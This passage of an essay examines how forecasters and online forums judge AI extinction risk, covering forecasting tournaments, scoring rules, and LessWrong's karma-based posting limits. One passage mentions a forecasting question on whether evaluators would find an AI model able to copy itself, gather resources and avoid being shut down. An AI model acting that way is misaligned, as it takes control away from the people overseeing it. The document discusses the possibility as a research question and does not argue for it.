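The second part is zero only if p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Some other sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain error instead of its square, Mia would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by pretending to be certain. Karma also doesn't ensure that honest forecasts do best, because readers give it to whatever they like.

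The Good Judgment Project, which won the government tournament, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams that could talk on special forums. According to *Research Summary*, an account of studies of such teams, the best teams wrote longer explanations and spread the discussion more evenly among members. A team's accuracy on a question rose with the share of members who took part, up to about 50–60%. Better forecasters may just enjoy writing explanations, but the findings at least suggest that discussion needn't ruin a group's judgement.

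Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score. If extinction happens, nobody can collect a prize. If it doesn't, a forecaster who said 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0018 and one who said 0.38% gets 0.00003, both nearly perfect. Survival would also hardly show which forecaster was right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be correct would be only 50.7% sure of the lower one if humanity survived to 2100.

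*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) therefore proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. This resembles the party game in Czynski's essay, but the choice of group is supposed to encourage accuracy. If the forecasters in that group are accurate and their answers are hidden, a good way to predict what they will say is to work out the right answer.

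Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, which the economist Ezra Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave a third no incentive. The first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. But the experiment used questions whose answers the researchers could soon check, and superforecasters are good at those. If superforecasters are badly wrong about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards people for copying their mistake.

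### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger's organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear war, disease, climate or long-run risks in general. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
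2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that both kinds of forecaster worked together.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote over five million words. Teammates voted on which comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. These votes resembled karma, but they didn't affect anyone's accuracy score. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the long-run questions, participants gave their own opinions without reward, then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. The main published estimates are the unrewarded opinions.

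Each participant dealt mostly with a few others. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Participants could build a reputation within a team, but no one had a public reputation total that carried over between questions.

The median estimates for 2100, from Rodriguez and Harris and a summary on the EA Forum, were:

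| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, private first forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, final forecast | 12% | 2.13% |

"Extinction" here meant a population below 5,000. The gap between the groups narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which by itself would have widened the gap. The experts' estimate fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times.

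Karger doubted that even this much convergence was real. It is statistically significant only if each person's forecast is treated as independent, but teammates had been talking for months. News may also have reassured the experts. Everyone went through the same stages, so there was no comparison group that skipped the discussions.

Unlike the readers in the cascade model, these participants mostly kept their opinions after seeing dozens of people disagree with them. They had already committed to a number in private, as peer reviewers commit to a score, and many had thought about the subject for years, whereas a newcomer who opens a forum post has done neither.

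Some arguments made no progress because they were about whom to trust. One expert relied on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Other exchanges were more productive, usually when someone pointed out a fact the other had forgotten.

McCluskey blamed part of the failure on LessWrong. After so much time there, McCluskey "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. If this is common, agreement on a forum can weaken its members' arguments even when they are right, because nobody there makes them practise answering people who disagree.

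Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply gloomy about everything or bad with small numbers. Both could use the historical record for natural disasters, and they disagreed about risks that had no such record. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

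Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, seemed to favour the sceptics. Among AI experts, the top-scoring fifth had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, against 3% for all the experts, but that fifth contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, and knowing each other's opinions does little to qualify them to judge the risk of extinction.

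### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because the participants hadn't engaged deeply enough. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

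Eleven sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk took part in the project. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists, recommended partly by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read essays and reports making the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

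They forecast existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to the attention AI had started getting from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them.

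The participants and organisers wrote about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement and would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought the chance of such a finding was only about 1%. If not, the concerned group would worry less, because years would have passed without the danger appearing. Learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

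Otherwise the two sides mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group's estimates depended more on progress in alignment research and on whether major powers went to war, while the sceptics' depended more on whether lethal new technologies appeared or an AI actually sought power. Economic growth and most measures of AI ability, which people often argue about, mattered little to either side.

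Both groups also said they would change their estimates considerably if their own peers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to have found new evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to agree with them. Peers' opinions are reliable evidence only if peers say what they think. If people who have changed their minds keep quiet to avoid downvotes, their peers will wrongly take the silence to mean that nothing has changed.

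Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The two sides also largely agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of long-term risk were closer. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, although these outcomes included misery and large population losses as well as extinction.

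The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. No single forecasting question can settle which starting point is better.

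The project shows that two sides can understand each other for weeks, with no score beside anyone's comments, and still end up more than a hundredfold apart, so votes and reputations can't be the whole reason people disagree about AI risk. It doesn't show that debate about AI risk is generally useless, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and people in the middle might move more.

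### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

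The superforecasters and experts most visibly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

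These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their concern about the long-term risks. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world comparably, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, which is why progress alone might not settle the argument.

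By their own figures, superforecasters who now expect such AI soon should be several times as worried as they were in 2022, but still less worried than the experts were then. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly also looks weaker. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the tasks AI can complete half the time had grown from those taking skilled humans about an hour in March 2025 to those taking as much as 27 hours. This is evidence about AI's abilities, but the participants had disagreed mainly about what capable systems would do.

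The institute now also runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as tracking what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The survey's second round, *Wave 2* (2025), covered 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts came from computer science, industry, economics and policy research, so people who work on AI safety can't dominate the result as easily as in a forum vote.

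For one question, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI agents at OpenAI solved one of these problems less than a year after that survey closed, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Forecasts on such questions can be scored within a few years, while the panelists are still taking part.

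The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel for the first time repeated a question, which was how AI would affect society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether people change their minds as events unfold.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. When a question opens, the site hides this forecast for a while so that the first few predictions don't influence the rest. This is close to what Alex Turner proposed for LessWrong comments, and it has a similar limit, because once the forecast appears, everyone who arrives later sees it and the early forecasters can revise their answers.

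A visible forecast can create agreement without adding knowledge. Suppose three people privately estimate a risk at 1%, 5% and 30%. If they then see the median, 5%, and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 3%, 5% and 17.5%. The range has halved, although nobody has learned anything except what the others thought. Keeping the private estimates would let readers see how much of the agreement arose after people saw the median.

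The tournament kept participants' private forecasts, and their medians of 6% and 0.5% suggest that a hidden stage preserves real disagreement. But hiding the forecasts from other participants didn't make them independent, because the background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' private median was 6%, though many of them already had firm opinions, so the notes may have made little difference to them. The public seems easier to sway. When the institute gave the public examples of rare events and asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

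Published forecasts can also influence people outside a tournament. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with LessWrong users, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. He suggests acting on the experts' view but keeping one's own estimate separate, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. This would help prevent cascades, but people would have to publish both numbers, and a vote can record only one.

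### Who takes part

The differences between these groups may owe as much to recruitment as to scoring. The table shows how each group came together.

| Group | How people came to take part | Median risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Good record on short-term questions, then volunteered | 0.38%, extinction by 2100 |
| Tournament AI experts | Applied, then selected for expertise | 3%, extinction by 2100 |
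| Concerned group, 2023 | Recommended and chosen for high estimates | 20%, existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | Invited as conference authors; 17% replied | 5–10%, extinction or a similar disaster |

The last row shows the survey that Wikipedia's article cites. Its sample is the broadest of the four, but people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The questions also differ, so even identical groups would have given different answers.

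About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts probably knew the arguments and people on the EA Forum and LessWrong, so their private estimates may already have reflected years of reading there. Metaculus may have the same problem. In summer 2022 its users put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because the site attracts people who worry about such risks, which hiding the community forecast can't correct.

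Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real and the experts were wrong. The most worried experts may have stayed away too, preferring to spend the time reducing the risks. If both happened often, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than most superforecasters, and the experts who took part were less worried than most experts. The real gap between the two groups would then be wider than the tournament found.

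Superforecasters are selected for their record on scored questions. In a large comparison of forecasters that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over seven months, most governments stay in power and most crises pass, so scoring favors people who expect things to go on much as before. That expectation made superforecasters the best forecasters of ordinary events, and it also divides them from people who fear AI.

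## Downvotes, posting limits and the critics of high AI risk estimates

Since 2023, LessWrong's software has restricted how often people can post if other users downvote them heavily, so votes there affect who can keep arguing as well as which comments people see. The sceptics in the forecasting tournaments, who put the risk from AI at a fraction of a percent, faced no such limit.

The limits apply to every subject, but they grew out of a surge of interest in AI. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the LessWrong team wrote that many newcomers seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument, and that it would probably tighten moderation. The number of newcomers jumped in April 2023, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Time* essay and other news about AI. Moderators were spending about 20 minutes a day on posts and comments from new or downvoted users, and found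 it emotionally exhausting to keep deciding what to allow.

At first the moderators set limits by hand. They looked for fairly new users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, read the comments, and limited people to one comment a day if their writing seemed too weak. They held comments about AI to a higher standard because so many of them were poor.

### Who can write how often

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes the system that took over much of this work. The software checks a user's total karma, their karma from their last 20 posts and comments, and how many different people have downvoted those items. A user's votes for their own writing don't count towards their recent karma.

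Newcomers with less than 5 total karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week. If their total falls to −1, they can write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks. This rule has no minimum number of downvoters, so one person's vote can be enough. The team compares the rule to a spam filter and apologises to the honest newcomers it will sometimes catch.

The remaining limits depend mostly on recent karma. For comments, the list dated January 2025 is:

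| Karma from last 20 items | Downvoters needed | Total karma | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | Under 2,000 | 3 a day |
| −1 or less | 3 | Any | 1 an hour |
| −5 or less | 4 | Any | 1 a day |
| −15 or less | 4 | 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or less, past month only | 5 | −1 or less | 1 a week |

Similar limits apply to posts, from one a week at −15 to one every four weeks at −60. Most of the comment limits don't apply under the user's own posts.

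The announcement is inconsistent about who faces these limits. In an undated edit, the team wrote that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, but the list includes that condition only for the harshest limits. The team may have meant only those, or may not have updated the rest of the list. An early commenter quoted the −15 and −30 limits without any condition on total karma, so the team has clearly softened some rules.

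About a year after the January 2025 update, a user who thought they met none of the listed criteria could post only three comments a day. They learned from LessWrong's public moderation page that users need at least 2 net karma from their last 20 items to avoid that limit. Presumably this user's total karma was positive, so at least the mildest limit still affected people in good standing. The exact rules are in the site's public code, which the team can change without editing the announcement.

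### Two unpopular comments

Suppose Lena has 300 total karma. Of her last 20 comments, 18 have 2 points each from other readers. The other two, in which she took the unpopular side of an argument about AI, are at −21 each. Her recent karma is 18 × 2 − 2 × 21 = −6. If at least four people downvoted those comments, she is limited to one comment a day under the published list. But if the team's edit covers this limit, Lena is exempt because her total karma is positive.

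Just four readers could do this. If each has 1,000 karma, their strong votes are worth 6 points apiece, so together they could take both comments to −24.

How often Lena can comment next depends on luck. If her next comment gets 4 points, it replaces one of her old 2-point comments among the last 20, her recent karma rises to −4, and she can write three comments a day again. But the team says most comments get no votes. If her next five get none, five of the old 2-point comments drop out of the last 20, her recent karma falls to −16, and she can write only one comment every three days. If nobody votes on the later ones either, and she writes only under other people's posts, the two unpopular comments will keep her commenting limited for about seven weeks.

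The team requires several downvoters so that one angry opponent acting alone can't restrict a user. A member of the team later admitted that this doesn't work very well, because the software counts downvoters across all 20 items. Anyone who writes a lot will have picked up a few stray downvotes. If a user had 10 points of recent karma and three earlier downvoters, one more opponent could bring them to −6 and four downvoters by casting two strong downvotes worth 8 points each.

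The team member suggested a separate button for readers who think a person should comment less overall, so that an ordinary downvote would count only against the comment. The user who had raised the problem doubted that voters would use the button fairly, since few would read the person's other comments first.

Others worried about the behavior the limits would encourage. One user who had hit a limit advised people to strong-downvote bad comments on their own posts and never reply to them. They also suggested filling the quota with dull comments that nobody would vote on, until the unpopular ones dropped out of the last 20. Another user said they had become reluctant to strong-downvote anything except trolling, spam and the worst nonsense. If considerate voters hold back like this, less considerate voters have more influence.

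### Limits compared with bans

In *What's with all the bans recently?*, a defender of the limits preferred them to bans because restricted users can still complain and take part in discussions of their own posts. The limits also lift automatically when a user writes better comments, whereas on some older message boards warnings accumulate until a large share of long-standing members have lost their accounts.

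Another LessWrong user trusted bans more than posting limits, because a ban keeps somebody out openly, while a limit lets everyone in but slows the spread of some opinions, which readers may not notice. At one comment a day, a sceptic who gets eight replies needs eight days to answer them, and by then most readers have left. Someone who agrees with the majority gets fewer objections and has less need to reply. In the discussion of *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a moderator called the limits an experiment and had also wondered whether one contribution a day "stifles conversation".

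Moderators imposed one of the early manual limits on a user who had argued that pausing AI development would be very costly. The user pointed out that 99 of their comments, about a tenth of the total, had more than 5 karma, and that a new account would have faced fewer restrictions. A moderator replied that the user's last 20 comments averaged only 0.9 points, including the user's own automatic upvotes, so other readers had downvoted them overall. The moderator also thought many of them contained more assertion than argument. Another member asked the team to relax the limit, arguing that the user held an important and underrepresented view. The user may well have argued poorly while still contributing useful dissent.

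A member of the team thought the automatic limits affected very few people, but hadn't checked. A user responded that they had waited seven days to post their reply. They believed a single reader had silenced them by downvoting a few comments in one exchange. A team member looked into it and found no sign that one person was responsible, but agreed that such a harsh limit after one exchange seemed "quite bad".

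Well-connected users can escape posting limits more easily than newcomers who disagree with most readers, because they have more friends to tell. One restricted user had mentioned the limit to several others in private messages, and more than once somebody upvoted years of that user's old comments. A moderator said this was probably voter fraud. Another user complained publicly in the discussion of the announcement and soon found that the limit was gone.

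### The EA Forum and AI-written posts

The EA Forum's moderators later adopted the same automatic limits. They had noticed more new users posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text, and hoped the limits would keep it from crowding out better writing. They expected to adjust the thresholds for their own site.

One user accepted the need to deal with such text but feared that the limits would come close to banning people with unpopular views. A committed group could use strong downvotes to silence its opponents. The user proposed limiting people only if about two-thirds of the votes on their writing were negative. This rule would protect Lena. If her 36 points came from 36 normal upvotes and four readers each downvoted both unpopular comments, only 8 of the 44 votes, or 18%, would be negative.

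The same user wanted low-karma authors to be able to appeal quickly to a human moderator, and wanted the software to request a review of established authors instead of limiting them automatically. People with a good record rarely start posting floods of AI-generated text, so if readers heavily downvote one of them, the cause is more likely to be an unpopular opinion. The forum's staff promised to consider this once they had seen how the limits worked.

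Karma is also an indirect way to detect AI-written text, but one LessWrong user had seen obviously AI-generated posts reach about 20 karma. In July 2026 the EA Forum began testing a more direct method, which automatically labels posts based on a score from the AI-text detector Pangram. Staff had found that when authors had to disclose their own AI use, some disclosed too much and others claimed to have heavily edited text they had barely touched. If the detector works as well as the staff report, the forum has less reason to rely on posting limits that can also restrict human dissenters.

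### Critics with high scores

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* answers the charge that people lose karma simply for disagreeing. The team concedes that this sometimes happens. But it thinks the people who complain have usually argued badly, or repeated familiar points without dealing with the standard replies. It describes the usual pattern of votes like this:

| | Agrees with most users | Disagrees with most users |
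|---|---|---|
| Poor comment | Somewhat upvoted | Somewhat downvoted, or heavily if rude |
| Good comment | Upvoted | Heavily upvoted |

The team's main examples are two famous posts. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) criticised the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was the site's highest-scoring post for a long time. Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) challenged many of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting catastrophe, and another user recalled that it was also the highest-scoring post for a while.

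These posts show that LessWrong's readers will upvote attacks on the site's most prominent institution and its most prominent writer. But Christiano is an alignment researcher who takes the danger from AI seriously and thinks Yudkowsky overstates it. His high score doesn't show how readers would treat someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

In its own table, the team also describes a double standard, in which readers upvote poor comments that agree with them and downvote poor comments that don't. If each side of a thread posts 100 comments, half of them poor, and the site hides the poor dissenting ones, a visitor sees 100 comments for the majority view and 50 against it. The team accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether poor comments that agree should get upvotes.

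The team also holds newcomers who write about AI to particularly high standards and sends those who get downvoted to a thread for beginners' questions. This is understandable on a site that receives a lot of bad writing about AI, but it means that outsiders face the highest standards on the subject where the site most needs their contributions.

An outsider's objection may seem weak for reasons other than its logic. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview, begins with the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which sceptics rarely bother to learn. The sceptics therefore attack the belief's general plausibility, and the group complains that they haven't engaged with its specific arguments.

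In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and somebody else copied it to the EA Forum. One commenter there replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated their demand for empirical evidence in his early essays, and linked to LessWrong's page on "logical rudeness". The commenter may be right, but only people who know those essays can easily tell.

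A LessWrong user similarly shared *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an outsider's attack on a decade of efforts to reduce AI risk. The user strongly disagreed with much of it but could not easily recall a better essay by an outsider, and encouraged others to engage with it. Some members evidently want good criticism, though they may have to look for it themselves.

### Critics who stop writing

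In late 2025 a LessWrong user told the site's team that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had cut back on writing there because it was "grueling" and unrewarding. The user thought arguments for catastrophe faced lower standards than arguments against it, and that prominent pessimists could get away with being less polite. They also objected to how prominently the site featured pessimistic writing, including MIRI's book.

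A member of the team agreed that the site tended by default towards evaporative cooling, in which people with minority views leave and the average opinion of those who remain becomes more extreme. The name comes from the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. For example, suppose 20 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 40 put it at 10% and 40 put it at 40%. The average is about 20%. If the 20 most sceptical members leave, it rises to 25%. The members at 10% are now the site's sceptics and have to answer everyone else. If half of them tire of this and leave too, the average reaches 30%, although nobody has changed their mind.

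The same thing can happen if sceptics never join. In a debate from the site's early years, one user argued that votes could deter them even if readers judged every comment purely on its quality. If most of the skilled writers on a site already share its views, and many of the opponents who post are cranks, a visitor will see high scores on comments that agree with those views and low scores on comments that disagree. A well-informed sceptic might reasonably conclude that they were unwelcome and never post.

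The team said it did a few things to counter this, such as favouring new authors and people with new perspectives when choosing which posts to promote, but not "a huge amount". One member tried to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently than other writing, but did not know whether they were being too lenient or not lenient enough. The user who had raised the problem accepted that the team tried hard and did better than most teams would. But the user thought that LessWrong had become a gathering place for people who expect catastrophe, and that moderation could do little about that.

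Nobody in the exchange publicly named the critics who had cut back on posting, and the team asked for the names in private, which suggests that it had no list. People also write less because they get new jobs or have said what they wanted to say. LessWrong could compare how often sceptical and worried authors return after posts with similar scores. If the sceptics returned less often, hostile replies or isolation would be more likely causes than karma.

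### What downvotes do to authors elsewhere

Studies of other sites disagree about whether downvotes drive people away. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, a gaming site and a site about Korean entertainment. It paired well-received comments with badly received ones that had similar text and came from users with similar histories, then compared each user's next three comments.

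Authors whose comments were poorly received went on to write more, but their later comments were worse, and they voted more negatively on other people's comments. Authors whose comments were well received neither improved nor wrote more. Authors who got no votes were the most likely to leave.

In this study, however, a comment was "badly received" if its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for that site, among comments with at least ten votes. The cut-off was 73% on CNN and 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as badly received. Many of the "punished" commenters had received mostly upvotes, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how a LessWrong user at −21 would react.

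The matching was also rough. Cheng and colleagues estimated each comment's quality with a model that used only its words and short phrases. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the actual votes, accounting for about 5% of the variation. When people rated 171 comments without seeing who wrote them, their ratings agreed better with the predictions than with the votes. But a model like this can't detect whether an argument is sound. If the badly received comment in a pair was in fact worse, its author may have been having a bad week and would have written more bad comments whatever the votes. A LessWrong user who made a similar criticism suggested having people rate the matched comments too.

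A newer study of Reddit avoids part of this problem. Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 users for 61 days, according to Dolan's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (2026). They relied on people's tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A fall in total karma from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100, though both are losses of 2 points. If the first user then behaves differently from the second, the likely cause is that they noticed the loss.

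Users who lost a noticeable amount of karma posted more, and tended to continue until they had regained it. They kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them and also tried new ones. In a separate comparison, users whose intensely worded comment on a subject fell below zero tended to write about that subject more mildly the next time.

The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* makes clear that this last finding covers only people who returned to the subject. It leaves out anyone who decided never to mention it again, and on a forum about AI risk those might be the people who matter most. The researchers also don't know whether the results hold for emotional subjects such as politics and religion. They raise the possibility that a community where everyone moves towards moderate opinions is also an echo chamber.

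Two other studies differ on whether downvotes reduce participation. *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) found that downvotes on people's questions made them less likely to ask or answer again, though those who did wrote longer posts. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) found that a restaurant-review site received fewer but better reviews after it disabled downvotes. If downvotes mainly discouraged people from posting, removing them should have produced more reviews.

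The Reddit users responded to lost karma by posting more until they had won it back. LessWrong's limits prevent heavily downvoted users from doing this, so we can't infer from the Reddit results whether LessWrong's critics would stay. The finding about authors who got no votes may be more relevant, and it fits the Stack Overflow experiment in which a planted upvote made newcomers slightly more likely to keep posting. A sceptic whose careful comments get no reaction may leave sooner than one who provokes an argument.

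### Why famous critiques and complaints prove little

People remember Karnofsky's and Christiano's posts because they succeeded. If LessWrong users had published 40 excellent critiques over the years and readers had downvoted 35 of them into obscurity, the other five would still make an impressive list.

Both authors were also well known. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Christiano was already a leading alignment researcher. The experiments with hidden names suggest that their reputations would have helped their scores, so an unknown author with the same arguments might have scored lower. It is also unclear how good the posts were compared with others. If they were the site's best posts that year, they could have reached the top even with a large penalty for disagreeing.

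Complaints are no better as evidence, because people tend to blame downvotes on their conclusion even when the cause was a bad argument. The people who were most discouraged may have left without complaining. Moderators can read and judge the comments, but most moderators come from the same community as the voters and may share the same blind spots.

One restricted user's comment scores show how easily people can interpret votes differently. The user looked at their own highest-scoring comments and concluded that LessWrong rewards criticism delivered with slight condescension. Another reader found that the top three, with 15, 13 and 7 points, all expressed disagreement or worry, but so did many of the comments that scored below zero, and the high-scoring ones seemed no more condescending than those. The user's lowest-scoring comment, at −9, was about "doomers", and the user thought the word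 itself had annoyed people.

A fair test would compare posts of equal quality that reach opposite conclusions about AI risk. Researchers could remove the names and scores from old posts and ask judges from both sides to rate the arguments. If sceptical posts had less karma than equally rated posts that estimate a high risk, and their authors were equally well known, readers would probably be penalising the conclusion. The test would need hundreds of posts because karma varies widely between them. The judges would have to include people who reject the site's usual assumptions, or their ratings might share the bias the test is supposed to measure.

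### Arguments that nobody develops

Even in a perfectly fair vote, people can only compare arguments that somebody has written. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks this is a major reason to distrust very high estimates of AI risk. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

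Sempere quotes a colleague who compares this to Christian theology. Many people defend Christianity full time, but few spend their careers refuting it, so the defenders may seem to be winning to a fair-minded reader who weighs the published arguments. Similarly, a neuroscientist or engineer who thinks the case for AI risk is obviously wrong will usually work on something else. Their reasons might sound weak beside replies that other people have polished for a decade, but might sound much stronger if the sceptic had spent years on them too.

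Sempere adds a second effect. Some people who worry about AI say that every newcomer has a different objection, and that they can persuade each one by discussing it. Suppose there are six independent objections, each with a 15% chance of being correct, and that any correct one would defeat the case. Each newcomer raises one objection, learns that it is 85% likely to be wrong, and reasonably gives it up. But the chance that all six are wrong is only 0.85⁶, or about 38%, so everyone accepts a conclusion that would look doubtful to someone who weighed all the objections together.

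On a forum this could happen without any unfair votes. Six sceptical comments under different posts might each get a good reply with a higher score, and nobody would weigh the six objections together.

Sempere also describes social pressure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, had estimated the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, which tends to give a lower number. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this method is biased. Sempere felt that friends expected people to treat this as settled, but thought it more sensible to give each side some weight. Sempere found it suspicious that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, though they might hear better arguments there.

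None of this shows that the risk is low. The colleague points out that biologists have built up a similar stock of answers to creationists, and biologists are right. New scientific theories also begin with a few devoted supporters and many critics who don't bother to study them. A better test would be whether people become more or less worried as they learn more, provided they didn't choose to learn because they were already worried.

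The second forecasting project comes close to such a test. Its sceptics studied the case at length and hardly changed their estimate, though they had been firm sceptics from the start.

Sempere takes AI risk seriously, estimating about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and concedes that the essay partly attacks views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds. Sempere also gave only a 40% chance that people would be able to build advanced, power-seeking AI by 2070 and considered AGI soon fairly unlikely. These doubts look weaker now, because AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. The argument about selection doesn't depend on those forecasts, because it concerns who has had a reason to write.

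To get the missing arguments, somebody would have to pay capable sceptics to work on AI risk for years, as funders already pay people who are worried about it. Hiding scores, raising the thresholds for posting limits or abolishing downvotes would not produce those arguments.

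## Counting votes differently: trust networks and agreement across camps

Sceptics who do write on LessWrong still depend on how the site counts votes. Karma is a sum of votes, with veterans' votes counting for more. Apart from that weighting, forty votes from close allies raise a score as much as forty from people who rarely agree with each other.

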